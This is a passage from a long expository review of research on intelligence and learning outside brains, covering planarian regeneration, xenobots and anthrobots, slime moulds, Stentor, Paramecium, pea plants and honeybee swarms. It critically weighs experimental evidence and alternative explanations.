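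The 2019 study also had no control for regeneration, so some of the changes it found might appear whenever a planarian regrows its head. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) added that control in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*. They compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six intact worms and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water. Expression of 132 of 39,721 genes differed between the barium worms and the intact worms, and 42 of these genes had also changed in the worms that regrew from tails. These counts are hard to compare with those from 2019 because the earlier study examined heads rather than whole worms. Several of the 132 genes help move ions, as expected if the worms had changed how they control ions. Others are involved in the immune response, possibly because bacteria multiplied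 on the remains of the old heads.

Kapsetaki and colleagues also wanted to know whether individual worms had found different solutions, which the pooled samples from 2019 could not show. Ten of the 12 worms had similar gene activity. The other two may represent a second solution, but two worms are too few to be confident. The researchers conclude that the results don't fit the idea that each worm finds its own solution among many. Regrowing in a group also made little difference to gene activity, with only two transcripts differing consistently between worms that regrew alone and worms in groups of 30.

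This could still be the result of a search if only one or two solutions exist, but an inherited response would also produce nearly the same result in every worm. Compared with the other two worms, the ten also had more activity in genes for responding to heavy metals such as copper and cadmium, though this is only a hint of an old defence at work. The team analysed only worms that had regrown completely, so any that responded differently and died are missing from the data. Measuring transcripts also kills the worm, so nobody can follow one animal from its first response to its last and see whether it tried anything that failed.

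### Frog faces, tail eyes and newt kidneys

As a tadpole becomes a frog, the organs of its face move to new positions. Levin's laboratory has produced tadpoles in which these organs start in the wrong places. McMillen and Levin (2024) write in *Collective intelligence* that these tadpoles still become normal frogs, because the organs take unusual paths. The goal is a normal frog's face, the obstacle is the scrambled starting arrangement, and the alternative means is a different set of movements. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the frog's face would also be scrambled, so something must correct the movements according to where the organs are.

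McMillen and Levin call this "an ideal example" of James's definition. The organs cannot be following a fixed sequence of movements, but a homing torpedo can also reach its target from many starting points, by reducing its error. To show that the organs do more than that, an experimenter would have to block their path and see whether they could get around the obstacle by first moving away from their final positions, as the dog must do at the fence.

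The laboratory has also produced tadpoles with no eyes on their heads and one eye on the tail. The nerve from this eye can connect to the spinal cord but does not reach the brain directly. In an automated test with coloured light, the tadpoles learned to use what the eye detected. The goal here is to guide behaviour by light, the obstacle is the missing direct connection to the brain, and the alternative means is a route through the spinal cord. Levin describes the animals as able to see. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, use the more cautious term "light sensitivity", which is closer to what this test can establish.

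The tail eye is a remarkable result, since no ancestor of these tadpoles had to cope with one. But the tadpole that learns the task has a brain, so the experiment mainly shows how adaptable a nervous system is. The cells outside the nervous system do something more modest, which is to form a working eye where eyes don't normally grow.

The newt kidney tubules are a better test of ordinary body cells, because the goal is a normal tubule, the obstacle is oversized cells, and the cells themselves provide another way to reach the goal. The evidence also doesn't depend on Levin's laboratory, since Gerhard Fankhauser described these newts in the 1940s.

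Early embryos can compensate for another kind of disturbance. McMillen and Levin describe experiments in which researchers scratch the sheet of cells from which a bird embryo develops. Until they heal, the scratches separate groups of cells, and each group starts to form its own embryo, which can produce conjoined twins. Cells that would have formed part of one body instead form most of another, so genes alone do not determine the number of embryos. The compensation is imperfect, because conjoined twins often have organs on the wrong side. McMillen and Levin suggest that cells between the two embryos may not correctly establish whether they belong to the left side of one or the right side of the other.

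### Biobots

Biobots put cells into bodies with no evolutionary history, unlike the bodies that the embryos and worms were building or repairing. The first were xenobots, named after the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In 2020 Kriegman, Blackiston, Levin and Bongard used an evolutionary algorithm to search for arrangements of skin and heart muscle cells that would move. The algorithm generated designs, tested them in simulation, kept the best and varied them over many generations. The team then built some of the successful designs by hand from frog cells, and the contractions of the heart cells pushed them along.

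The computer's selection of designs produced the shape and most of what looked like problem-solving. The programmers set movement as the goal, and the program searched for ways to achieve it before anyone had assembled the cells. The designs' success showed that engineers could partly predict how a living body would move, but not that the cells would have found another way to move if the first had failed.

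Later xenobots could swim without being designed by a computer. In the procedure that Fotowat and colleagues describe, an experimenter cuts a piece of tissue from the top of an early frog embryo, and within about half an hour it closes into a ball. By the third day it has grown cilia, tiny beating hairs that carry it through the water. The same kinds of cell form a tadpole's skin, where their cilia move fluid over the surface. This beating makes the xenobot swim because its body is free to move.

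Kriegman and colleagues reported in 2021 that groups of xenobots could push loose frog cells into piles, some of which developed into new xenobots. A computer search found that C-shaped xenobots kept this going for more generations than spherical ones. Here too, the computer improved the shape, and the cells' behaviour followed from their shape and surroundings. *Wetware network-based AI* lists regeneration and "environmental memory" among the abilities of xenobots. Regeneration is more relevant, because a body that closes a wound is returning to an earlier state after a disturbance. The memory that researchers demonstrated in 2021 came from a fluorescent protein they had added, which permanently changes colour under a certain kind of light.

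Anthrobots, which followed in 2023, are made of adult human cells from the lining of the windpipe. In a gel, these cells grow into hollow balls with cilia on the inside. When experimenters dissolve the gel, the balls turn inside out and can swim. In the 2023 experiments, anthrobots also induced repair in a damaged layer of neurons in a dish, which was surprising and might be medically useful. The repair isn't yet evidence of intelligence, because the neurons may have healed in response to chemicals or physical contact, and the anthrobots may have no tendency to bring about the repair by other means.

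Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* that anthrobots could also heal themselves. They also examined how anthrobots form. Of 28 that they tracked, 16 remained dormant single cells, nine grew by merging with others and three each grew from one cell. Merging and growing alone are two ways of making a ball, which sounds like variable means, but no one had blocked one way to see whether the cells would switch to the other. The team found that 8,992 of 22,518 transcripts differed between anthrobots and the cells they came from, including transcripts of genes that are normally active in embryos. But comparing anthrobots with the original cells can't show how much of this change would occur in any ball of airway cells.

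The newest biobots have neurons. Fotowat and colleagues kept frog embryo cells apart for three hours, which causes them to become neural cells. They then put clumps of these cells inside each biobot's tissue before it closed. The cells grew into neurons with branches and apparent synapses, and calcium signals, a common measure of neural activity, showed that they were active. These "neurobots" were larger and more elongated than biobots without neurons. A control group that received extra cells without the three-hour separation didn't grow this way, so the neurons may be responsible for the difference in size and shape. In half-hour recordings of 46 neurobots and 48 ordinary biobots, the neurobots tended to be more active and moved in more complex ways. They also responded differently to drugs that act on neurons.

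More complex movement is not necessarily more intelligent, and a random signal from the neurons could make a path more complicated. The team could not connect particular neural activity to particular movements. Every neurobot had a different arrangement of neurons, and the flattened ones that were easiest to film moved less. To test flexibility, researchers would have to give a neurobot something to reach, put a barrier in the way and see whether it found a detour more often than a biobot without neurons. The recordings of spontaneous swimming did not test this. Self-healing is the closest any of these biobots have come so far to reaching a goal despite interference, and many ordinary tissues also heal.

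### Feedback or intelligence

A developmental biologist can accept all the successful results and explain them without mentioning intelligence. In planarians, β-catenin and *notum* act on each other through feedback loops. Such a system can have two stable states, like a light switch. A brief change in voltage could push it from one to the other, where it would remain, which would explain why two-headed worms stay two-headed. Natural selection explains why the system usually ends up in the right state. Planarians often reproduce by splitting in two, so a lineage that regularly regrew the wrong end would soon die out. Embryos have always varied in the size and position of their parts, and mechanisms that evolved to correct this ordinary variation may also cope with the more extreme changes that experimenters make.

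McMillen and Levin answer the objection that tissues merely follow the rules of chemistry by pointing out that human brains do too, so a chemical explanation doesn't rule out intelligence. They are right, but the argument from feedback and evolution doesn't depend on cells being chemical. According to that argument, error correction explains what the tissues do, leaving nothing for intelligence to explain. People who define intelligence as any success in reaching a goal by different means can reply that feedback is how tissues manage to be intelligent. The disagreement is then partly about what "intelligence" means, although one can still ask which description leads to better experiments.

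Levin accepts that standard. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024), he says a framework should be judged by whether it leads to new research and discoveries, not by whether it can explain results afterwards. He hopes his framework will eventually lead to an "anatomical compiler", a system that would translate a drawing of an organ into signals that get cells to build it, but he says biologists are still extremely far from having one.

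Recutting the normal-looking worms is the strongest example so far. Durant and colleagues were testing whether voltage served as a "pattern memory", and the idea of memory gave them a reason to cut animals that other experimenters would have set aside as unaffected. The experiment was good and its result unexpected, but anyone who thought of regeneration as a switch with more than one stable state could have had the same idea. Long before, and without a theory of intelligent tissue, the biologist T. H. Morgan, whom Durant and colleagues quote, had suggested that the polarity of regenerating animals might be electrical and that animals with misplaced parts offered a way to test this.

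The 2026 barium study drew more on the intelligence reading. If worms search for a solution, it is natural to ask whether each finds its own and whether being kept with other worms helps. A biologist who expected a standard stress response would have had less reason to sequence the worms one by one. Nearly all the worms ended up in the same state, and being kept with others made little difference. Thinking of the worms as problem-solvers therefore led to a useful experiment, but its results fit a standard stress response at least as well.

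An experiment on learning could separate the two readings more clearly. Worms would adapt to barium, lose their tolerance in fresh water and then go back into barium. If they had learned something, they should regrow tolerant heads faster the second time, or with fewer unnecessary changes in gene activity. They should show no improvement if their stress response is fixed. The test would need care, because proteins left in the worms' cells from the first adaptation might speed up the second.

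### Evidence from other laboratories

Work from outside Levin's group also supports the idea that electricity affects the direction of regeneration. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* describes how Marsh and Beams used electrical signals in the 1940s and 1950s to control which end of a planarian fragment became the front. At the University of Aberdeen, Rajnicek, Ihalainen and colleagues studied the voltage gradient inside planarians (*Bioelectrical control of axial regeneration in planaria flatworms*, 2019). Iglesias and colleagues silenced *β-catenin* and obtained planarians with heads all round the edge. This confirms that the genetic part of the system can produce extra heads, but doesn't show that voltage normally controls that part.

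Other laboratories have made moving balls of human airway cells with cilia on the outside. Gumuskaya and colleagues cite several methods, including growing the cells in small wells without a gel. The basic behaviour of anthrobots therefore does not depend on one group's procedure. The claims about neuron repair and changes in gene activity would need their own replications.

Two-headed planarians have a longer and more disputed history. Levin's group once reported a two-headed worm among 15 that had travelled in space, and critics objected that such worms also occur naturally. *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration*, the group's reply, argued that the critics had mostly cited other species, and that the group had observed many thousands of *Dugesia japonica*, the species it used, over 17 years. Natural occurrence matters when interpreting a single worm from space, but it matters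 much less for the octanol experiments, in which about a quarter of several hundred fragments grew a second head.

The lasting change after octanol most needs independent confirmation, because the argument for a stored target depends on it. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* (2025) describes microscopic flatworms of another kind that grew a second head without any drug. The researchers cut six of them, and none of their descendants had two heads. Worms that divided without being cut had no two-headed descendants either. This doesn't contradict the octanol results, because both the species and the cause were different. But it shows that having two heads is not enough to make a flatworm keep producing two-headed worms, so the persistence in *D. japonica* must have some further cause. Another laboratory could check that persistence fairly easily,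 using worms from a different colony, octanol, spring water and a scalpel.

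## Learning without neurons: slime moulds, single cells and plants

Researchers have tested whether slime moulds, single-celled pond organisms and plants can solve problems and learn. Unlike flatworms, these organisms have no neurons.

### Mazes and railways

*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould that spends part of its life as one giant cell, called a plasmodium. The cell is a flat network of tubes that can grow as large as a hand. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues in Japan laid pieces of it throughout a small maze, where they merged into a single cell that filled every passage. The team then put food at two exits. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* describes how the cell withdrew from the detours and dead ends and kept only the shortest path between the food sources.

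The maze had a choice of two passages in two places. The slime mould usually kept the shorter passage where the two were 33 and 41 mm long, but kept either one about equally often where they were 44 and 45 mm long.

In 2010 Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues placed a *Physarum* plasmodium at the position of Tokyo on a miniature map and put food at 36 points representing cities in the region. In some trials they also shone light on the mountains and water, because the slime mould avoids light. Within about a day it had connected the food sources in a network that resembled the region's railways. In the trials with light, the networks had about the same total length as the railway, and routes between cities were about as direct. The railway was less vulnerable to damage. Breaking one link at random would cut off part of it about 4% of the time, compared with about 14% for the slime mould's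 networks.

A simple feedback loop can explain how the slime mould does this. Its rhythmic contractions push fluid back and forth through the tubes. Tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker, which lets them carry still more, while the others shrink.

Suppose two tubes of equal width connect the food sources, one 3 cm long and the other 6 cm. The longer tube has twice the resistance, so if 90 units of fluid move between the food sources, 60 flow through the short tube and 30 through the long one. Suppose each tube then adjusts so that its conductivity, or how easily it lets fluid through, is proportional to the flow it has just carried. The short tube now has twice the conductivity of the long one and is still half as long, so the next 90 units split into 72 and 18. In the round after that, the split is 80 and 10. The ratio doubles every round, and by the tenth round the short tube carries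 about a thousand times as much as the long one.

The same rule suggests why the slime mould was undecided in one part of Nakagaki's maze. After ten rounds, a 33 mm passage has nearly nine times the flow of a 41 mm one. A 44 mm passage has only about 25% more flow than a 45 mm one, so a small chance difference in initial width could easily decide the outcome. In the Tokyo model, Tero's team kept changing which pair of cities the fluid flowed between, which kept many tubes in use and produced a network instead of a single path.

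The flow divides between the routes without any part of the cell having to compare them. *Cognition spaces* points out that the flow obeys the same equations as electric current in a network of resistors. The energy lost in each tube is proportional to its length times the square of its flow, divided by its conductivity. In the first round of the example, when the tubes conduct equally well, the actual split loses 3 × 60² + 6 × 30² = 16,200 units of energy, while an even split would lose 18,225. The fluid takes the split that loses less energy for the same physical reason that current does.

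In that paper, published in January 2026, Ricard Solé, Levin and colleagues call the maze experiment "hybrid cognition" because they think the solution comes from the organism and the experimenter's maze together. Without a maze or an arrangement of food, *Physarum* spreads out irregularly. The maze walls restrict where it can grow, and its ordinary growth then produces what looks like a solution.

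This is true, but it also applies to a rat in a maze, and people don't give the walls half the credit for what the rat does. The walls set the problem, while the slime mould's tubes eliminate the longer routes. Solé and colleagues themselves say that the maze contains no information about the best solution. A better reason to share the credit is that Nakagaki's team had filled the maze with slime mould beforehand, so the cell didn't have to find the exits and only had to withdraw from passages it already occupied.

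In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues tested *Physarum* with a real detour. They put food behind a U-shaped barrier that would trap a cell moving straight towards the food. *Physarum* leaves a trail of slime and tends to avoid places where it finds slime. On clean agar, 96% of the cells reached the food. Only 33% did when the researchers had coated the whole surface with slime, so that a cell could no longer tell where it had been.

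The dog at the fence has to make this kind of detour, which a homing torpedo can't make. The slime mould gets out by using a very simple external memory, the trail it leaves on the ground. The experiment is therefore better evidence of intelligence in the field's sense than the more famous maze, although the slime mould presumably inherits its strategy of avoiding its own trail.

### Habituation and what can pass for it

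Learning is harder to demonstrate, because simpler processes can cause the same change in behaviour. The simplest form of learning is habituation, in which a response weakens when a harmless stimulus is repeated. But a response also weakens if the organism is too tired to keep making it (fatigue) or if its sensors become less sensitive (sensory adaptation), as when people stop noticing a smell.

An experimenter can test for fatigue by switching to a different or stronger stimulus. If the organism responds fully, it isn't exhausted. Sensory adaptation is harder to exclude, because the new stimulus may act on different sensors. The experimenter can help rule it out by showing that an unrelated disturbance restores the response to the original stimulus, or that the organism habituates faster the second time, after its response has recovered.

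In 2016 Romain Boisseau and colleagues in Toulouse tested *Physarum* with quinine, a bitter substance that it avoids. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes how, once a day, a plasmodium had to cross an agar bridge, with or without quinine, to reach fresh food. At first the cells were reluctant to cross the quinine, but according to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor*, their aversion gradually weakened over five days. Cells that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so they were neither too tired to respond nor generally less sensitive to chemicals.

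*Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* reports habituation after four days in a separate experiment with the same procedure, so the basic result is repeatable. But the caffeine test leaves one other explanation open. Earlier work linked the habituation to chemicals that the cell absorbs and retains. A cell that already contained quinine might avoid quinine less on the next bridge and still avoid caffeine. In a follow-up described in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, the habituation persisted when a trained cell fused with a genetically identical one, but fusion would also mix any stored quinine.

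The repeat experiment gives some reason to doubt that stored quinine is the whole explanation. During training, the cells' tubes changed from a tree-like pattern to a mesh, and disrupting or redirecting this network afterwards affected the learned behaviour. If the behaviour depended only on quinine inside the cell, merely rearranging the tubes should not affect it.

The evidence from *Stentor coeruleus* is stronger. This trumpet-shaped cell, about a millimetre long, attaches itself to surfaces in ponds and filters food from the water. It contracts into a ball when something jolts it, which protects it but stops it feeding, so it benefits from ignoring harmless bumps. In 1969 David Wood reported that *Stentor* cells gradually stop contracting when someone taps them repeatedly. A habituated cell still contracts after a stronger jolt, so fatigue can't explain the change.

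A Harvard team tested this on a much larger scale in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*. A device tapped dishes of cells from below 60 times, paused for one to five hours, and then tapped them another 60 times. The team tested 100 cells in each of twelve combinations of timing. During the break the cells largely recovered their tendency to contract, but in the second series of taps they stopped contracting sooner than in the first.

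The team explains this with a leaky integrator, a model that works like a leaking bucket. Each tap adds some water, a fuller bucket makes the cell less likely to contract, and the water drains away between taps. One bucket can explain why the response fades and then recovers. But once it has drained, the cell should respond to the second series just as it did to the first. The team therefore thinks the cell must also have a second, slower store that keeps some trace of the first series. Recovery and faster relearning also varied independently across the different timings, as expected if they depend on separate stores. Neither simple fatigue nor the simplest kind of sensory adaptation would produce this pattern.

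Researchers only partly understand how the cell stores this trace. The UCSF news article *No Brain Required* (2026) attributes *Stentor*'s learning to molecules like those that neurons use and suggests that learning may be a fundamental feature of life. But the research paper, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), found that two drugs that stop cells making proteins sped up *Stentor*'s habituation, contrary to their effects in animals. Perhaps newly made proteins normally help to restore the response. *Stentor* and neurons may therefore use many of the same molecules but store memories differently.

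### Trying something else

A related species, *Stentor roeseli*, does something closer to what James meant by intelligence. Early in the twentieth century, the American biologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that it responds to an irritant with a series of different actions. Later researchers doubted this, partly because a 1960s attempt to replicate it failed, but that attempt used *S. coeruleus* instead.

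In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena tried again with the right species, using a fine tube to release plastic beads near the cell's mouth. A cell would bend away or reverse the beating of its cilia, which pushed the beads off. If the beads kept coming it would contract, and eventually it might let go and swim away. Individual cells often skipped steps, but the milder responses tended to come first. Once a cell had contracted, it was about equally likely to contract again or swim away at the next irritation.

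The goal here is to escape the beads, and the cell changes its means when the first ones fail. That fits James's definition better than habituation does, since a habituated cell just stops responding. But the cell may only have a fixed set of responses with different thresholds. Irritation could build up until it triggered bending, then contraction, then departure, without the cell needing to register that bending had failed. An experimenter could test this by having contraction stop the beads while bending never did. A cell that learned from the results should start to contract straight away, whereas one with fixed thresholds should still bend first.

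Human cells can also respond to the timing of stimuli. People remember material better when they study it in several short sessions than in one long one. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University looked for a similar effect in two lines of human cells that were not working neurons, one originally from nerve tissue and the other from kidney. The researchers had engineered the cells to make a glowing protein when they switched on a gene-control pathway that neurons use in forming memories. Four three-minute pulses of chemicals, ten minutes apart, produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than a single twelve-minute pulse.

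Total exposure was the same, so the cells were responding to its timing. This suggests that part of the advantage of spaced study may come from chemistry inside individual cells and not only from connections between neurons. But the experiment doesn't show that a kidney cell can learn a task. The chemicals activated the pathway directly, and the glow had no effect on anything the cell needed to do. A pathway that becomes less responsive during a long stimulus and recovers during a pause would give the same result.

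### Associative learning in single cells

Associative learning is a harder test than habituation, because the organism has to respond to the pairing of two stimuli rather than to one alone. Sensitisation, in which a strong stimulus temporarily makes an organism react more to everything, is the process that most often looks like associative learning. A cell that has just received several electric shocks may flinch at a vibration even if it has not connected the vibration with the shocks.

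To control for pseudoconditioning, experimenters usually give a second group just as many vibrations and shocks, but separately. If both groups flinch equally, pairing made no difference. If only the paired group flinches, or it flinches much more, that is evidence of association.

The argument about whether single cells can learn goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Beatrice Gelber worked with *Paramecium aurelia*, a swimming cell that eats bacteria. According to Offord's *Infographic*, the cells ignored a bare wire in their water but gathered round one coated with bacteria. Gelber reported that after several sessions with the coated wire, they also gathered round a bare one. Donald Jensen objected that bacteria from the earlier sessions might have stayed in the water, so the cells could simply have been gathering where there was food.

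Gelber responded with further experiments, but most scientists sided with Jensen. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021), Gershman, Balbi and colleagues argue that her results deserve another look. Samuel Gershman told The Scientist (*Can Single Cells Learn?*) that "the criticism stuck" because it fitted what people already believed about single cells. That may well explain why so few people tried to repeat Gelber's work, but it doesn't show whether she was right. Repeating her experiments with modern controls would be more useful than arguing about the original ones.

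A later experiment on *Paramecium* paired vibrations with electric shocks. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* reports that the cells retained the response to the vibration for at least 24 hours, lost it when the vibration repeatedly came without a shock, and could then relearn it. They also seemed to distinguish a 300-hertz tone from a 500-hertz one. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the experiment didn't rule out sensitisation. This seems too harsh, because the experimenters included cells that received vibrations and shocks independently at random times, and they concluded that pairing accounted for at least part of the response. The bigger problem is that other attempts to condition similar cells with shock or heat have failed.

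Amoebae normally crawl towards the negative side of an electric field. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, 2021) built on earlier experiments that paired the field with an attractive chemical on the positive side. Many of the amoebae later crawled to the positive side when only the field was present. *Self-Organization and Information Processing* describes such learning as never before observed in individual cells, which overlooks Gelber's work. General sensitisation would be expected to strengthen an amoeba's usual response, not reverse it, so the reversal will be hard to dismiss if laboratories outside the original group can reproduce it.

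The newest claim comes from a 2026 preprint on *Stentor* from Gershman's laboratory, covered in Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*. The team gave cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten pairs the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, and after that the response faded. The rise would be expected if the cells had learned that a weak tap predicts a strong one, and the fall could be ordinary habituation. But a few strong taps might also make the cells react more to any tap. The most important check is a comparison with cells that received the same weak and strong taps unpaired, and Refractor doesn't mention one.

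*Physarum* may also learn the timing of events. In 2008 Nakagaki's group exposed it to puffs of cold, dry air at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. When the puffs stopped, some of the cells still slowed down when the next one was due. This looks like anticipation, though internal rhythms that had synchronised with the puffs could also produce the slowing.

Ignacio Loy and colleagues reviewed the evidence on associative learning in 2021 and were not persuaded that it occurs without neurons. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, who count them among the sceptics, report their objection that the evidence is not irrefutable. That is a very high standard, which some animal studies would also fail. But in the experiments on single cells, each promising result has too few independent replications with an unpaired control group.

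Some of the disagreement is only about how to define learning. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) contrasts a broad biological definition, any change in behaviour that results from experience, with a narrow one that requires conditioning or a change in the rules that govern behaviour. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* (2026) describes *E. coli* whose growth depended on the pattern of nutrient changes they had experienced. Cells that had experienced rapid changes coped better with new ones. This counts as learning under the broad definition but not the narrow one, and both sides can accept the measurements. Messer, Oña and Kost (2026), in *Trends in Microbiology*, likewise trace some of the debate about microbial cognition to ambiguous concepts.

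Conditioning experiments may not be a fair test of learning in cells, because psychologists designed them for animals such as rats and dogs, and a tap or a tone may mean little to a cell. McGivernLab's *Events* lists a workshop on this problem in Edinburgh in November 2026, with Loy and the *Stentor* researcher Wallace Marshall among the speakers. The workshop announcement says it "remains unresolved" whether such methods can simply be transferred to microorganisms.

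### Flatworms that lost their heads

Planarians have brains but can regrow them, so experimenters can test whether a memory survives the loss of the brain that formed it. In the 1950s and 1960s James McConnell and others reported that the worms could learn to associate light with a shock, that they kept the memory after regrowing their heads, and that untrained worms acquired it by eating trained ones. The claims about cannibalism became notorious, and by the end of the 1970s most of the psychologists involved had moved on to other subjects.

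Kelso, Snyder and Gershman (2026), in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, repeated a basic learning experiment from the 1960s that had unusually good controls. Twelve worms saw a light for three seconds, with a shock during the last second, 125 times over two days. Another twelve received lights and shocks separately. If the paired worms learned, they should have contracted increasingly often when the light came on, before the shock. Responses rose by 1.4 per block of 25 trials in the original study but fell very slightly in the new one, and the paired worms did no better than the others. Tests with a more recent training method, different stimuli, a second species and worms from several places also showed no learning.

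The team also found a possible weakness in the old research. Two people scored the videos by eye and agreed on about 92% of trials, but most of those were trials in which neither saw a contraction. When at least one of them saw a contraction, the other agreed only 22% of the time. Earlier researchers had also scored worms by eye, and most of their recordings are lost or unavailable, so nobody can check their scores now. A bias towards publishing positive results may also explain some of the old successes, but Kelso and colleagues don't think it explains all of them, because different laboratories had independently replicated a positive result.

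The roundworm *C. elegans* can learn to avoid things with only 302 neurons, and a planarian brain has 10,000 to 12,000, so it would be surprising if planarians couldn't learn at all. Kelso and colleagues don't claim that they can't. Their result is also a reason to be cautious about negative findings in single cells and plants, since an organism that can learn may still fail a conditioning test that doesn't suit it.

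The best modern evidence for memory after decapitation comes from a 2013 experiment by Tal Shomrat and Levin, which used a different method. They kept and fed one group of planarians in rough-floored dishes for ten days, and kept another group in smooth dishes. A computer tracked the worms, which avoided the problem of scoring by eye. When the researchers later put food in a lit part of a rough dish, the worms that were used to the rough floor began eating sooner, and the difference lasted at least two weeks. The researchers then cut off the heads of both groups and let the heads regrow.

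At first the worms with new heads showed no clear benefit from their earlier experience. But after one brief feeding session in the rough dish, they were faster to eat than inexperienced worms that had the same session. Some effect of the earlier training had apparently survived in the rest of the body and made relearning quicker.

It isn't clear what survived. The nerve cords remained in place, so the trace may have been in neurons outside the brain, or the training may have changed how the body's sensory cells respond to a rough surface. Neither possibility would mean that ordinary body cells had stored a memory and copied it into a new brain. The failure of conditioning in 2026 removes much of the older support for this experiment but doesn't refute it, because the experiment tested familiarity with a place. Shomrat and Levin's result now needs to be replicated outside Levin's laboratory.

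### Peas, roots and plant intelligence

The best-known claim about associative learning in plants comes from a 2016 study of pea seedlings by Monica Gagliano and colleagues. Each seedling grew upwards towards a fork with two arms. For three days, a fan blew from one arm shortly before a light came on. For some seedlings the fan and the light were always in the same arm, and for others always in opposite arms. This controlled for a simple response to wind, because a plant that always grew towards the wind, or always away from it, would have gone the wrong way in one of the groups.

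In the test, the researchers left the light off and placed the fan so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the one last lit. In both groups, more than 60% of the seedlings grew into the arm where the fan predicted light. All the seedlings tested without a fan grew towards where the light had last been.

Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, and this time whoever judged the results did not know how each plant had been trained. The fan had no detectable effect. Gagliano's team replied that differences between the two set-ups might explain the failure. That is possible, but a larger, blinded experiment should count for more than a smaller one, so for now the evidence is against associative learning in peas.

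Plants may be capable of habituation. In 2014 Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa pudica*, a plant that folds its leaves when disturbed, from a height of 15 centimetres. The leaves soon stopped folding, and the effect was still there about a month later. The plants still folded their leaves when shaken, so they were not exhausted. But shaking may be a stronger stimulus, so the plants may only have become less sensitive, although that makes it harder to explain why the effect lasted so long.

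The strongest case for plant intelligence comes from how roots respond to their surroundings, not from learning. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (Pecere, 2026) describes how Charles Darwin and his son Francis found in 1880 that a root bends away when something presses on its tip, and that the tip can distinguish between a harder object on one side and a softer one on the other. They compared the tip to the brain of a simple animal, but noted that plants have no nerves. František Baluška, Stefano Mancuso and colleagues have revived the comparison. They point out that a root with an intact cap steers in response to obstacles and resources, but keeps growing in its previous direction after its cap is cut off. They conclude that plants make decisions and show "prototypic intelligence".

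Peas can also divide their root growth in a way that looks like weighing risks. In 2016 Efrat Dener and colleagues grew pea plants with their roots split between two pots with the same average nutrient level, which was constant in one pot and varied in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot. When it was too low for them to thrive, they grew more in the variable pot, where there was at least a chance of getting enough.

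Sceptics can explain much of this with local chemistry. A shoot bends towards light because the hormone auxin collects on its shaded side and makes the cells there grow longer. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, describes this mechanism, though she doesn't think such responses are merely automatic. The peas may also be responding to each pot separately, without comparing the two. Suppose root growth rises slowly at low nutrient levels, then steeply, then levels off. At a low average, occasional rich periods would add more growth than poor periods took away, while at a high average they would add less. Each half of the root system could then produce the observed pattern by following its own fixed rule.

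Rosciglione argues that, to count as cognitive, a plant would have to combine several signals according to context, select among alternative responses, use information that outlasts the stimulus, and adjust as a whole organism in ways that a simple link between stimulus and response can't describe. On this basis she accepts a minimal, non-conscious form of plant cognition. She rejects plant intelligence only in the strong sense of conscious, representational or deliberate problem-solving.

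Baluška and his colleagues could accept much of that and still call a root intelligent, because they use the word in a weaker sense. A root plausibly meets the field's working definition. It grows downwards, turns aside when it meets a stone and turns down again once it has passed the edge. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet cannot get around a card in this way. But two reflexes, one to touch and one to gravity, may be enough to produce the root's detour. A harder test would be to put a root in a U-shaped trap like the one Reid built for *Physarum*, where it would have to grow upwards for a while to get out.

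## Insect colonies: honeybee swarms and ants

Insect colonies matter to the study of diverse intelligence because they seem to solve problems that no single insect in them has solved. They can't show that intelligence is possible without neurons, since insects have brains. The best-studied example of a colony solving a problem collectively is how a honeybee swarm chooses a home.

### How a swarm chooses a nest site

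In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and they settle in a cluster on a branch. A few hundred scouts then look for a hollow tree or similar cavity, while thousands of other bees rest.

In the 1950s the German zoologist Martin Lindauer saw returning scouts perform waggle dances on the surface of a cluster. In each circuit, a bee runs forward while shaking her abdomen and then circles back to where she started. The angle of the run indicates the direction of a site, and its length indicates the distance. At first the dances pointed to many sites, but eventually they all pointed to one, and the swarm flew there.

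Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino explained much of the process in American Scientist in 2006. They worked on Appledore Island, off Maine, which has so few trees that the bees had to consider the researchers' nest boxes. A scout often danced 100 circuits or more after her first visit to an excellent box, and about a dozen after her first visit to a mediocre one. Scouts revisited their box several times and danced after each visit, with about 15 fewer circuits each time. Soon after a scout stopped dancing, she stopped visiting too. Bees that followed a dance inspected the box themselves before dancing for it, so one scout's mistake didn't spread far.

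The fading makes a difference in quality count for more. Suppose one scout starts with 90 circuits and another with 30. The first performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits in all, and the second performs 30 + 15 = 45. The first dance was three times as long, but the total is seven times as large. (The article calls this relationship nearly exponential, but with a fixed reduction of 15 the total grows roughly as the square of the first dance.)

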